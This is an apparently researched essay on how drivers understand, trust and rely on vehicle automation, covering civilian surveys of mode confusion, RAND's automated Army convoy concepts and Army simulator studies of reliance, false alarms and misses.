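In the survey by Mason and colleagues, only 12 per cent of people who bought a new car with adaptive cruise control, and 6 per cent of those who bought a used one, remembered the seller explaining when the system might not work as expected. Most of those who tried to learn about the system did so by driving with it or reading the manual. Soldiers could understand the limits better than these buyers because an army can order its drivers to attend a lesson, but they could also understand them less well because they may drive any truck in the motor pool, whereas a car buyer gets to know one car.

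This kind of knowledge seems to affect how people drive. In a 2021 simulator study by Gaspar and others, drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control reacted faster in several situations where it failed to respond.

Some drivers don't even know what equipment their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from 2021 or later whose models were listed in a consumer guide as having adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Yet 17.1 per cent said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent said it had no lane keeping. The owners were slightly more confident about lane keeping, though they were wrong about it more often. The guide may be wrong about a few cars, but probably not enough to explain figures this high.

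A simple function is not always easy to understand. Lane keeping is simple to describe, but it works unobtrusively, and owners who have never switched it on cannot observe what it does. Owners who were both confident and correct most often gave "I used it" as their reason. A Humvee driver has even fewer chances to learn about stability control through use.

### Modes that look alike

A car with partial automation has several modes because automated speed control and steering can each be on or off. The view through the windscreen is the same in every mode. Researchers use the term "mode confusion" for a driver misjudging which mode is active or overlooking one. This can happen even to a driver who fully understands each function.

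Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions*, asked 838 licensed drivers, mostly American and British, to imagine intervening while automation was driving. The respondents said who would mainly be controlling the steering, the speed and the distance to the car ahead. The table gives the percentage who said the driver would control each one in a car with partial automation.

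| The driver's action | Driver now steers | Driver now keeps the distance | Driver now controls the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| Turns the wheel | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Presses the accelerator | 44% | 73% | 86% |

Respondents agreed that when drivers use a control, they take over whatever it operates, but they split almost evenly over whether the car keeps controlling everything else. Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. In all nine, the car continues to control speed and distance after the driver turns the wheel, so nearly half the respondents would have been wrong about any of these brands. Fewer than 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know", so people seem to have been guessing without realising it.

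Wrongly thinking the cruise control is still on is a more serious mistake than wrongly thinking it has been cancelled, because the driver may not brake at all, rather than just being surprised when the car speeds up. About 15 per cent of respondents made the more serious mistake. They expected the car to keep its distance after they had pressed the brake, which switches that function off in all nine brands.

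Not all the respondents had used these systems (435 had tried adaptive cruise control and 284 lane keeping), and none were driving when they answered. But owners also misunderstand the systems. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, most owners of each brand believed that lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. This was true of the Fords and Nissans, but steering switched it off in the Teslas and GM cars of the time. Every owner in the sample used the system at least sometimes and had passed a short test on reading its display, so inexperience is a weak explanation for the mistake.

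Many of the same owners misunderstood whether their system allowed hands-free driving. Forty-five per cent of Tesla owners thought their system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although it required hands on the wheel. Fifty-nine per cent of GM owners thought theirs was not designed for extended hands-free driving, although it was.

But drivers may know more in practice than a questionnaire shows. Ford and Nissan owners were about half as likely as Tesla and GM owners to say they would take both hands off the wheel beside the swerving trailer, even after the researchers accounted for how often they usually drove hands-free. Perhaps drivers learn to stay involved when a system lets them steer along with it, whether or not they can explain how it works. Alternatively, more cautious people may buy Fords and Nissans.

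The argument that full autonomy is easier to understand than assistance is that the vehicle always drives itself, whereas a person using assistance must notice when the system stops driving. A passenger in a truck that needs no human help has no modes to remember. She doesn't need to know how its cameras work, just as she doesn't need to know how a colleague's eyesight works when he drives her.

Kim and colleagues, who also asked about SAE Level 3, provide some indirect support for this. More than nine in ten respondents knew that after a takeover request from the car, they would have to steer and control the speed and distance themselves. But when drivers intervened on their own initiative, Level 3 confused them at least as much as Level 2 did. After pressing the brake, 52 per cent thought they would be steering and 48 per cent thought the car would.

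Adding automation makes a system simpler to understand only if it removes the human's share of the work. Until then, it mostly gives the human more combinations to keep track of. Even with full autonomy, the officer who sends out a truck has to predict its failures to decide whether it is fit for the route, though the passenger no longer does.

### Where the pavement ends

A good understanding of what a system does can still fail at the system's limits. In a hypothetical case, a soldier has driven a supply truck with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control on a paved highway for two weeks. She thinks the system keeps her on the road, and every day it has. In fact, it steers between painted lines. On the highway, the truck would behave the same way under either description, so she has had no chance to discover that hers is wrong.

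On the fifteenth day, the pavement gives way to gravel at the start of a gentle bend while the truck is doing 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second). The driver can still easily see the road, a pale strip with scrub on either side, but the camera has no lane lines to detect. A well-designed system stops steering and sounds a chime, which she may not hear over the stones hitting the underside. A poorly designed one might follow a tyre rut instead.

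Suppose it switches off and the truck carries straight on. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a vehicle travelling straight drifts sideways by roughly

distance² ÷ (2 × radius)

so it is a metre out of position after about 25 metres. That takes 1.5 seconds. If she is looking at the road with her hands on the wheel, she will correct it easily. If she is checking a ridge for movement, a metre may be all the room she has.

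If she grabs the wheel in time, she can still make the second mistake. Like nearly half the drivers in the survey by Kim and colleagues, she may believe that steering has also cancelled the cruise control, and expect the truck to slow down. If the truck works like the nine brands of car, it will hold 60 km/h through a bend on loose stones until she brakes. When the pavement resumes a kilometre later, she has to know whether lane keeping has come back on by itself.

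She needed to know one more fact, that the truck follows painted lane markings. She could then have predicted trouble before the gravel started, and also on a highway with worn markings or under a layer of sand. She still couldn't have predicted every failure, because sun glare can blind the camera to intact paint. Better driving skills wouldn't have corrected her mental model of the truck. If anything, her skills made it worse, because she judged the gravel by how easy it was for her to see.

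### RAND's bridge to empty trucks

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, faced a version of this problem when it studied how the US Army should automate its convoys. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) compares three ways of using automated trucks with the Army's existing practice.

| Concept | Who is aboard | Fewer soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
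| Minimally manned | A crewed lead truck, and one soldier in the driving seat of each follower | 28% |
| Partially unmanned | A crewed lead truck, and nobody in the followers | 37% |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody in any of the trucks | 78% |

"Fully autonomous" has a slightly looser meaning here than "full autonomy" as defined earlier. According to *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian officer's staff-college paper that draws on the full RAND study, people at a control station would monitor these trucks and could drive them remotely if the automation couldn't cope.

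RAND recommended starting with the minimally manned convoy as a step toward empty followers. Cutting each cab from two soldiers to one provides about three-quarters of the reduction in risk that empty followers would (28 points out of 37), and the Army could do it sooner. Shawn McKay, who led the study, judged the minimally manned convoy ready for the Army to adapt and deploy in towns and on highways, while empty followers were several years away even on highways. Developers had mostly tested automated driving on well-kept roads with standard markings.

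The main tactical argument for keeping a soldier in a follower truck is that the truck may halt at an obstacle it can't handle, leaving the convoy exposed. A soldier in the seat can get it moving again within seconds. If the truck is empty, according to Perry, a driver has to get out of an armoured vehicle, cross to the stranded truck and climb in, possibly under fire. However, keeping soldiers in the trucks means that more of them spend the entire journey in cabs with little or no armour, which Perry counts against the idea.

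In the summary of the RAND study, McKay (2020) also recommends using the bridge stage, the minimally manned convoy, to collect sustained feedback from soldiers and improve the system before the Army removes them from the trucks. The RAND team worried that pressure to save lives could push the Army into using unmanned trucks before they were ready.

One objection is that the soldier in the follower must supervise the automation, as a driver does at SAE Level 2, and people are bad at this. In AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, William Horrey of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, said decades of research on vigilance had shown that monitoring and intervening when necessary is "something that humans are not good at". The minimally manned convoy also removes the second soldier in the cab, who might have noticed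 that the first had stopped watching.

McKay calls the soldier a source of "redundancy and robustness", but how well the soldier works as a backup depends on attention. Suppose that a follower fails without warning 20 times in a year. If a modest loss of attention lowers the share of failures the soldier catches from 95 to 80 per cent, the number missed rises from one to four.

How much this weakens RAND's argument depends on how the trucks fail. If a truck stops in the road, the soldier can see that it has stopped and drive it away, even if she wasn't watching and doesn't have a good mental model of the sensors. The bridge is a sound idea for failures like this. A truck that drifts quietly towards a ditch is harder to handle, because she has to expect the failure or catch it as it happens. RAND's best example is of the easier kind, and the civilian surveys suggest that drivers are poorly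 prepared for the harder kind.

RAND's researchers anticipated much of this. McKay calls the design of the soldier's role the "major technical drawback" of the concept, and says the concept's success depends heavily on showing the soldier what the sensors perceive, warning her through more than one sense, and communicating with people outside the truck. According to the summary, the remaining soldiers would also carry a higher mental load, and the Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. The recommendation therefore depended on solving a problem that carmakers have not solved either, despite having millions of customers to learn from.

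It is also unclear how much of what soldiers learn while riding in automated trucks will be useful once the trucks are empty. Their takeovers would show engineers where followers get into trouble, although nobody would know how many of those trucks would have recovered by themselves. The soldiers would learn to supervise a truck that they can take over at any moment. By September 2021, according to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021), soldiers at Fort Polk in Louisiana had ridden along while trucks drove themselves for at least 2,000 miles, typically with nine followers behind one crewed vehicle. A crew leading that many empty trucks would instead have to judge in advance which stretches of road the followers can manage, and would need that judgment far more than quick reactions.

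## When drivers hand over control and take it back

A driver who can take over her truck at any moment has to keep deciding whether to drive it herself or let the automation do it. Her decision depends on both her trust in the automation and her confidence in her own driving. A beginner who half trusts the automation may be glad to use it, while a sergeant with ten years of driving experience may trust it just as much and leave it off.

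### Weighing trust against self-confidence

In 1992 Lee and Moray proposed a model, based on how operators responded to faults, in which people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence that they could do the job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on the same choice, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence while deciding how much of the plant to run themselves. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) states the resulting rule that people whose confidence exceeds their trust will often do without the automation.

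The hedge is needed because the rule ignores the effort that each choice demands. A fuller version compares two expected costs:

cost of handing over = chance of a mistake by the truck that she fails to catch × harm + effort of supervising

cost of driving = chance of a mistake by her × harm + effort of driving

Both chances are the driver's own estimates. The first depends on her trust in the truck and the second on her confidence in her own driving. If supervising and driving take equal effort, she should hand over control whenever she thinks the truck is less likely than she is to make a mistake, which is the same as the simple rule.

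Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver is about to cross ten kilometres of open country, where a serious mistake would lose her 500 points. She thinks the chance of one is 2 per cent if the truck drives and 1 per cent if she does. She loses 4 points for the effort of supervising the truck, or 12 for driving it herself, mostly because she can't watch the hills while she steers.

- Handing over: 0.02 × 500 + 4 = 14 points
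- Driving: 0.01 × 500 + 12 = 17 points

She hands over control even though she thinks she is the better driver. On a safe road with no hills to watch, driving might take only 6 points of effort. The total for driving would be 11, and she would drive herself. Her trust and her self-confidence are the same on both roads, so an officer who saw her switch the system off on the safe road would be wrong to conclude that she had lost trust in it.

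The same sums show how overtrust causes harm. Suppose dust on the first road raises the truck's real chance of a mistake to 5 per cent. Handing over now carries a penalty of 29 points, but she still does it because she reasons correctly from the mistaken belief that the chance is 2 per cent.

Whether a driver hands over control also depends on how well she thinks she can catch the truck's mistakes, which is a different skill from driving. Researchers have begun to treat it separately. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation*, a civilian paper from 2025, is about drivers' confidence as supervisors. A good driver who is confident about both skills could reasonably hand over control or keep driving.

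### The Army's simulated convoy

*Paradigm Development for Identifying and Validating Indicators of Trust in Automation* (Drnec and Metcalfe, 2016) describes the design of a US Army experiment that gave drivers this choice, and *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. Each driver sat at a full set of controls on a motion platform at the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, facing three screens, and followed a lead vehicle around a two-lane circuit. Pedestrians kept appearing, and the driver had to press a button to classify each one. This second task roughly stood in for a soldier's lookout duties, since it took attention away from the road.

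Drivers could switch the automation on or off whenever they liked. Each person did five drives of about 12 minutes. One had no automation, two had automation that controlled only the speed, and two had automation that also steered. The researchers call this last type "full" automation, but it is only partial automation (SAE Level 2) because the driver has to supervise it. Each type came in a good and a bad version. The bad version was less precise at holding its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and it recovered more slowly after a gust of wind or a change in that vehicle's speed.

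According to *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks*, a 2022 reanalysis of the data, each driver started with 500 points and could earn another 100 by completing the course.

| Mistake | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Leaving the lane, or the permitted gap of 5 to 20 metres | 2 |
| Missing or misclassifying a pedestrian | 5 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 50 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 100 |

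The researchers told drivers which functions they would have on each drive, but not whether they were getting the good version. Drivers could see their score as they drove, and a better score earned them more money. This design is neat because it scores the driver's mistakes and the automation's mistakes on the same scale, so an observer can tell which should have been driving. Its weakness is that the worst outcome was a smaller payment. Trying out an unknown system typically risked a few 2-point penalties, so drivers had good reason to experiment with it, whereas a soldier on a mountain road does not.

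### How use changed during a drive

Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, found that drivers used poor automation less and less as a drive went on. With better automation, use fell less and sometimes rose. They describe these trends as changes in trust, but they inferred trust from use. A driver who noticed the truck wandering out of its lane and simply wanted to stop losing points would produce the same trend.

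They also found that features of the course strongly influenced when drivers used the automation. The expected-cost comparison predicts this, because a bend or a crowd of pedestrians changes how well the truck and the driver would each perform and how much effort each choice takes. A driver can therefore switch the automation on or off without changing her general opinion of the truck. An army would learn very little about trust by comparing how much two convoys used their automation without allowing for their routes.

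*The Impact of Automation Conditions on Reliance Dynamics and Decision-Making*, another 2022 reanalysis, covers 16 of the drivers. It measures reliance at any moment as

reliance so far = time with the automation on ÷ time since the start

In the first 50 seconds, drivers relied on the bad automation slightly more than on the good. By the end of the drive, the average driver had used the good speed control 77 per cent of the time and the bad one 43 per cent. When the automation also steered, the figures were 68 and 32 per cent. These figures average over the whole drive, so they are slow to reflect changes in behaviour. A driver who left a bad system on for the first three minutes of a twelve-minute drive and never used it again would still finish at 25 per cent. By the end, drivers were therefore probably using the bad versions even less than the final figures suggest.

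Bustamante Orellana and Kang (2023), working with the same 16 drivers, also conclude that people need about 50 seconds to judge the automation. That figure surely depends on how often the simulator tested the automation. Gusts and speed changes repeatedly exposed the bad version's faults, whereas a truck that met the Army's reliability target could run for weeks before its driver saw the system fail.

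Bustamante Orellana and Kang estimated trust as a weighted sum of a driver's recent performance, risk and reliance, choosing the weights that best predicted whether the automation would be on. The predictions were highly accurate, but past reliance is one of the inputs, and a driver who has the automation on now will probably still have it on a second later. The result shows that habits persist, and it would be much the same if the drivers had no attitude to the automation.

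### What the best and worst drivers did

*The Impact of Automation Conditions* sorts the drivers into three groups by score. Three drivers finished every drive above 400 points, two finished every drive below 300, and the other 11 were in between. The table gives the share of the drive each group spent with the automation on.

| Drivers | Good speed control | Bad speed control | Good speed and steering | Bad speed and steering |
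|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three best | 89% | 65% | 56% | 19% |
| Eleven in the middle | 79% | 41% | 71% | 31% |
| Two worst | 53% | 22% | 68% | 55% |

The two worst drivers made both errors that Parasuraman and Riley named. They left the good speed control off for almost half the drive, which looks like disuse, and left the bad steering system on for more than half of it, which looks like misuse. If that pattern held in a larger sample, it would be hard to sort soldiers into those who trust too much and those who trust too little, because drivers like these would belong in both groups.

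The best drivers also switched more often, and for shorter periods, than the worst in three of the four automated conditions. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making*, had already found a similar pattern when they compared the two best drivers with the two worst. The best used the automation for short periods throughout the drive, while the worst stayed in either automated or manual driving for long periods.

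The comparison is between three people and two, so it is weak evidence that drivers should switch often. The researchers also defined the groups by a score that itself depends on how people used the automation. Frequent switching may have earned the points, or skilled drivers may have had attention to spare and used some of it on switching. In a real truck, every handover could also cause the mode confusion that civilian drivers experience, and the simulator's scoring had no separate penalty for that.

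More automation didn't produce better scores. *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics* reports that after the first 200 seconds, drivers scored higher on average with the bad speed control than with the good system that also steered. The paper attributes this to drivers losing concentration when they had less to do. That may be right, but a system that controls both speed and steering also has more ways to lose points. Scores for manual driving fell between those for the good and bad steering systems, but manual driving is a weak baseline because it was also the practice lap and didn't affect anyone's pay.

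The same paper proposes a measure of relative risk for deciding when to use the automation:

relative risk = points lost with the automation on ÷ (points lost with it off + 1)

The paper treats a relative risk above 1 as a reason to drive by hand, which is a mistake because the formula doesn't account for how long the driver spent in each mode. Suppose a driver loses two points a minute in either mode and has the automation on for nine minutes out of twelve. She loses 18 points with it on and 6 with it off, giving a relative risk of about 2.6, even though the two modes are equally risky. The paper's finding that more reliable automation had a higher relative risk may mean only that people used it more. Points lost per minute in each mode would be a better guide, though it would need adjusting if drivers handed over control on the easy stretches.

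### Four groups of drivers

Neubauer and colleagues studied whether people differ in how they react to automation. They recruited 24 people and analysed the 19 with complete data. Drivers noticed how reliable the automation was, and their ratings on two trust questionnaires rose above their starting level after the more reliable version and fell below it after the less reliable one. On both scales, differences this large would be rare if reliability had no effect (p = 0.002 and p = 0.008).

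The researchers then used a statistical method to look for natural groups of people based on their age, personality scores, attitudes to uncertainty and initial ratings of trust, stress and workload. They found four groups.

| Group | People | Character, compared with the others | Trust ratings | Driving violations | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Oldest, outgoing, keen on novelty | High after good automation, with a smaller drop after bad | More | Prone to overtrust |
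| 2 | 6 | Most emotional about uncertainty | Sharp drop after bad automation, especially when it steered | Fewer | Undertrust |
| 3 | 3 | Agreeable, low on conscientiousness | Higher after good automation, lower when bad automation steered | Fewer | Best calibrated |
| 4 | 4 | Youngest, most neurotic, fond of predictability | Drop after bad automation | More | Biased against automation |

The evidence only partly supports labeling Group 1 as overtrusting the automation. Neubauer and colleagues expected overtrust because of the group's personality scores, and found some support for it because the group's trust fell little after the automation performed badly. They also argue that members showed more anger and fear when driving themselves than when the automation drove. But their text and captions give different axes of the graph for human driving, and the finding would be reversed if the text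 were correct.

Groups 1 and 4 both committed more violations, but Group 4 was wary of automation from the start, so we can't tell from violations alone whether drivers trusted the automation too much or too little. The obvious test is whether Group 1 left the bad automation on longer than the other groups did, but Neubauer and colleagues don't report those times.

The groups are also tiny. An ordinary statistical test comparing one score between the group of three and the group of four would detect a difference only if the averages were about two standard deviations apart, which is enormous for a personality effect. One unusual person could create or hide a gap that large. With about 13 scores for each of only 19 people, the method could also easily find groups that wouldn't appear among another 19.

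The trust results have a subtler problem. The researchers grouped people by their initial trust, then compared how much each group's trust changed from that level. People who happen to give an unusually low rating at the start tend to give a higher one later, whatever the automation does, and the reverse is true of people who start unusually high. Some differences between the groups would therefore appear even if everyone reacted to the automation the same way.

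A study this small can show that an average may describe hardly anyone, and it can suggest groups to look for in a larger sample. Stress, for example, rose with automation in Group 2 and fell in Group 3, so the average would have hidden both changes. But the study can't show how many of a commander's drivers will overtrust their trucks. Even if all six of the 19 people, about a third, really were overtrusting and the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 57 per cent.

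It is also unclear whether the results apply to soldiers. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* refers to the participants as soldiers, but Neubauer and colleagues describe them only as people aged 18 to 65 with normal or corrected eyesight. Most soldiers are younger than 65, and the Army has trained them to drive in convoys. By Lee and Moray's rule, that training could make them more confident in their own driving and therefore less willing to hand over control.

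### Faces

Drivers fill in questionnaires only after the drive. The Army researchers hoped to measure trust from moment to moment using drivers' facial expressions, perhaps so that a truck could one day respond to it. A webcam filmed each driver, and software converted movements of the facial muscles into scores for happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and contempt.

Facial expressions were a poor indicator of driving performance. Groups 1 and 2 were more expressive, but Groups 1 and 4 committed more violations. Average expression also didn't differ significantly between good and bad automation, although the same drivers' questionnaire ratings did. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that expression depends more on the person, including how outgoing they are, than on performance.

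They still see promise in the method if a computer first learns what is normal for each type of person. Group 2, for example, reacted most strongly to violations, and Group 4 to handovers in either direction. But these patterns come from the same small groups. More recent civilian work is also discouraging, including *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025).

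### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

If questionnaires predicted what soldiers do, an army could use them before a convoy left to identify who was likely to stop watching the road. The best recent military test of this is an aviation study from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The participants were 17 active-duty military aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours.

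Each aviator did four jobs at once on a computer for about five minutes: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. Aviators could hand any job to the automation, either on their own initiative or after a prompt that appeared when performance slipped. Each completed four trials, two with automation that was 70 per cent reliable and two with automation that was 90 per cent reliable. They rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one.

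People with a more trusting disposition gave the system higher ratings. But neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they chose to hand a job over or whether they followed a prompt. Reliability made no detectable difference to use. The job itself made a large one. In 68 trials, this is how often aviators handed over each job without a prompt:

| Job | Trials with an unprompted handover |
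|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 |
| Tracking a target | 51 |
| Handling communications | 25 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 |

Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. So they handed over jobs that needed constant attention and accepted help when overloaded, regardless of how much they said they trusted the automation. We would expect this if they compared the effort of using automation with the effort of working by hand, because manual work takes the most effort in these cases.

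Ranes and colleagues call the result a "belief-behavior gap" and warn against relying on questionnaires alone. The warning is fair, but the study doesn't show that trust is irrelevant. With only 17 people, a simple correlation between disposition and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The two reliability levels were also fairly close, and the researchers suggest that aviators may have found both good enough.

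The questionnaires were also imprecise, because aviators gave one rating for the whole system after each trial even though they treated its four functions very differently. An aviator who trusted the automation with resources but not with the radio might have given it a middling score, which would not predict how they used either function.

Ranes and colleagues didn't ask the aviators how confident they were of doing each job by hand. Under Lee and Moray's rule, reliance on automation depends on how a person's trust in it compares with their self-confidence. Two aviators who trust the automation equally but differ in self-confidence should therefore behave differently, so a weak link between trust alone and use isn't evidence against the rule. To test the rule, researchers would have to ask about both trust and self-confidence for each job, before the person chooses whether to use the automation.

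Each extra 10 per cent of time with the automation on was associated with about one more point of task score. Yet aviators who used it more didn't report a lower workload, perhaps because they were still checking on it. If the same is true of truck drivers, automation may not free them to watch for an ambush as an army hopes, even when they use it willingly.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a civilian driving study of partial automation, higher trust ratings tended to go with longer overtaking times and larger deviations from the car's path. The paper describes this result as exploratory and possibly specific to its scenario. It also isn't clear whether trust influenced the driving, since a driver who took longer to overtake may have felt safer and therefore given a higher rating.

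Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, put drivers in a simulated Level 3 car that began to tailgate the vehicle ahead. They analysed data from 50 people, who each experienced this failure four times, with and without a warning and in light and heavy traffic. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.66 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 per cent before the session to 28 per cent afterwards.

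Correa-Jullian and colleagues regard silent failures as especially damaging to calibration. But a driver should trust a car less after it tailgates someone without alerting her, so a lower trust rating might equally mean that her calibration has improved. Whether it has depends on how often the car would fail on an ordinary trip, and four failures in about 20 minutes is not typical.

The drivers' confidence that they could take back control, meanwhile, hardly changed. Lower trust with steady self-confidence should make people take over sooner and hand over control less often. Correa-Jullian and colleagues have the data to check this, including reaction times and crashes, but have left that analysis for later work.

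## Why drivers refuse or switch off automation that works

A driver has good reason to switch off automation that has just tailgated another car, but armies also worry about drivers who switch off systems that would have helped them. *Effects of Augmented Situational Awareness on Driver Trust in Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Petersen, Tilbury and colleagues, 2017) describes a planned Army-funded experiment at the University of Michigan. Its premise was that many military drivers refuse to rely on a vehicle's autonomy, sometimes because they don't trust it.

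Soldiers do accept some automation. *Army outfits first vehicles with electronic stability control* (Parsons, 2015) describes an evaluation in Nevada in July 2012, when military drivers tried heavy mine-resistant trucks with and without stability control. They all agreed that it made driving safer, and most expressed "complete trust" in it. This is weak evidence, because the Army office that was fitting the system also ran the evaluation, and Parsons doesn't give the number of drivers. But it suggests that refusal depends on what the system does and how often it bothers the driver.

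### False alarms

As in the AMAS example, most warnings will be false when real hazards are rare, even if the sensor is good. Suppose a collision-warning system judges 10,000 objects over several weeks of driving, and only ten of them are real hazards. The system warns the driver about 95 per cent of the hazards and, by mistake, about 1 per cent of the harmless objects. The share of warnings that are real is

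(hazard share × detection rate) ÷ (hazard share × detection rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

which is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9 per cent. The driver hears about 100 false warnings and nine or ten real ones. The table shows what happens if the system or the road changes.

| System and road | Hazards caught | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
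| As above | 9.5 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches every hazard | 10 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 9.5 of 10 | 10 | 49% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1%, but detection falls to 80% | 8 of 10 | 10 | 44% |
| Original system, ten times as many hazards | 95 of 100 | 99 | 49% |

Catching every hazard barely helps, because the false warnings come from the 9,990 harmless objects. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, but with the same sensor and software, engineers can do that only by making the system less sensitive, so it misses more hazards. They need a better sensor or better software to avoid this tradeoff, which *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes for automatic emergency braking in civilian vehicles.

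A driver who hears mostly false warnings may still be wrong to ignore them. Suppose 9% of warnings are real, the effort of looking up counts as 1 point of harm, and hitting a hazard she hadn't noticed counts as 500. If she would otherwise have missed the hazard, ignoring a warning does an average of 0.09 × 500 = 45 points of harm, so she should look up every time. But if the same system braked hard instead of sounding a buzzer, more than nine in ten emergency stops would be unnecessary, and each would put the truck behind at risk. A driver who keeps the buzzer and turns off the automatic brakes may therefore be right to do both.

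The opposite error is a miss, in which the system fails to warn the driver of a real obstacle. *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) compared misses with false alarms in a simulator experiment partly funded by the Army. Eighty people, whose average age was 25, did a search task while the car drove. One group's car made no errors. In every 12 events, the second group's car gave four false alarms, the third's missed four obstacles, and the fourth's made two errors of each kind.

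Misses lowered trust more than false alarms did (t = 3.82). The published statistics (F(3, 156) = 23.33) imply that the type of error accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. The analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treats each person's two drives as if they came from different people, but an effect this large would probably remain under a stricter test.

The scoring may help explain why misses hurt trust more than false alarms did. In their plan for the experiment, *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019) intended to deduct five points whenever the car made an emergency stop, so a miss could cost a driver money, while a false alarm mostly took a moment of her attention. They also cite an earlier study in which false alarms hurt trust more.

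Even if one miss does more harm than one false alarm, drivers on a real road may experience far more false alarms. The Michigan drivers had equal numbers of each, whereas a driver in the first row of the table has about 100 false alarms and, on average, half a miss. The two errors also change behaviour differently. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues note that, in earlier research, people who had experienced false alarms tended to respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, while people who had experienced misses watched the system more closely and took over without being asked.

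### Mistakes on the first day

*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment by a Michigan team in which 36 people each drove four times. The warnings were either always right or 30 per cent false, and the road was either clear or foggy. The team put the false alarms at the second, third and fifth of ten encounters because earlier work suggested that early failures damage trust more than later ones.

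*How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that false alarms lowered trust among 37 drivers and fog made little difference, as in preliminary results from 27 of them. The drivers were right to trust the simulated warnings as much in fog, because the warnings worked as well there as in clear air. But a soldier who trusted a camera as much in dust as in clear air would be making a mistake. Because the false alarms always came early, the experiment can't show how much their timing mattered.

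The timing of a mistake could matter a lot outside the laboratory because a driver who switches a system off stops learning about it. Suppose a good system makes a visible mistake in one encounter out of 100. Of 100 new drivers, about ten will see a mistake in their first ten encounters. If those ten switch it off for good, they will go on thinking it fails at least one time in ten. The other 90 keep using it and, over time, get a more accurate idea of how often it fails.

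Yet rejecting a truck after one early mistake can also be reasonable. Suppose half the trucks in a motor pool have faulty kits that make a mistake in one encounter out of five. A driver who sees a mistake in her first ten encounters is then about 90 per cent likely to be in a faulty truck. She needs to know how the kits have performed for other drivers before she can tell whether the mistake was bad luck or a sign of a faulty kit. According to *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a civilian paper, earlier research found that users were insensitive to a system's reliability unless they had an accurate description of it or feedback.

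### Driving that feels wrong

A truck can drive safely and still annoy the driver by braking late or staying too close to the edge of the lane. In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, a civilian study, 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla with partial automation on real roads. They overrode its lane centring 3.1 times a minute and kept their feet on or just above the pedals while using adaptive cruise control.

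These drivers left the system on and corrected it, which is arguably how a driver should treat partial automation, and the researchers count this as active involvement. But correcting the steering every 19 seconds is also work, and a driver could reasonably decide that steering by herself would be easier.

A soldier may have a practical reason to reject the automation's driving style. If she wants to keep to the middle of the road because bombs are usually planted at the roadside, a system that returns her to the center of her lane steers her closer to the danger, even though it is working as designed. Letting drivers adjust their lane position would address this problem better than urging them to trust the system more.

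### Not knowing what the system has seen

A driver who can't tell whether the truck has detected a wreck ahead has to keep watching for wrecks herself, so the automation frees little of her attention. In 2017, a Michigan team planned to test whether giving drivers more information about the road would increase their trust, but the plan described only expected benefits. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) reported the results.

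The researchers analysed data from 30 drivers recruited from a university, with an average age of 25.7. Eighty per cent had never used adaptive cruise control. Each person did three simulated drives of about ten minutes on a highway with a 70 mph limit. The car kept its speed and lane but couldn't steer around a stopped vehicle. Four stopped vehicles appeared on each drive, two or three of them in the car's lane. The driver had to take over for those, or the car would make an emergency stop.

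Meanwhile, the driver searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os, earning one point for each correct answer. The driver lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

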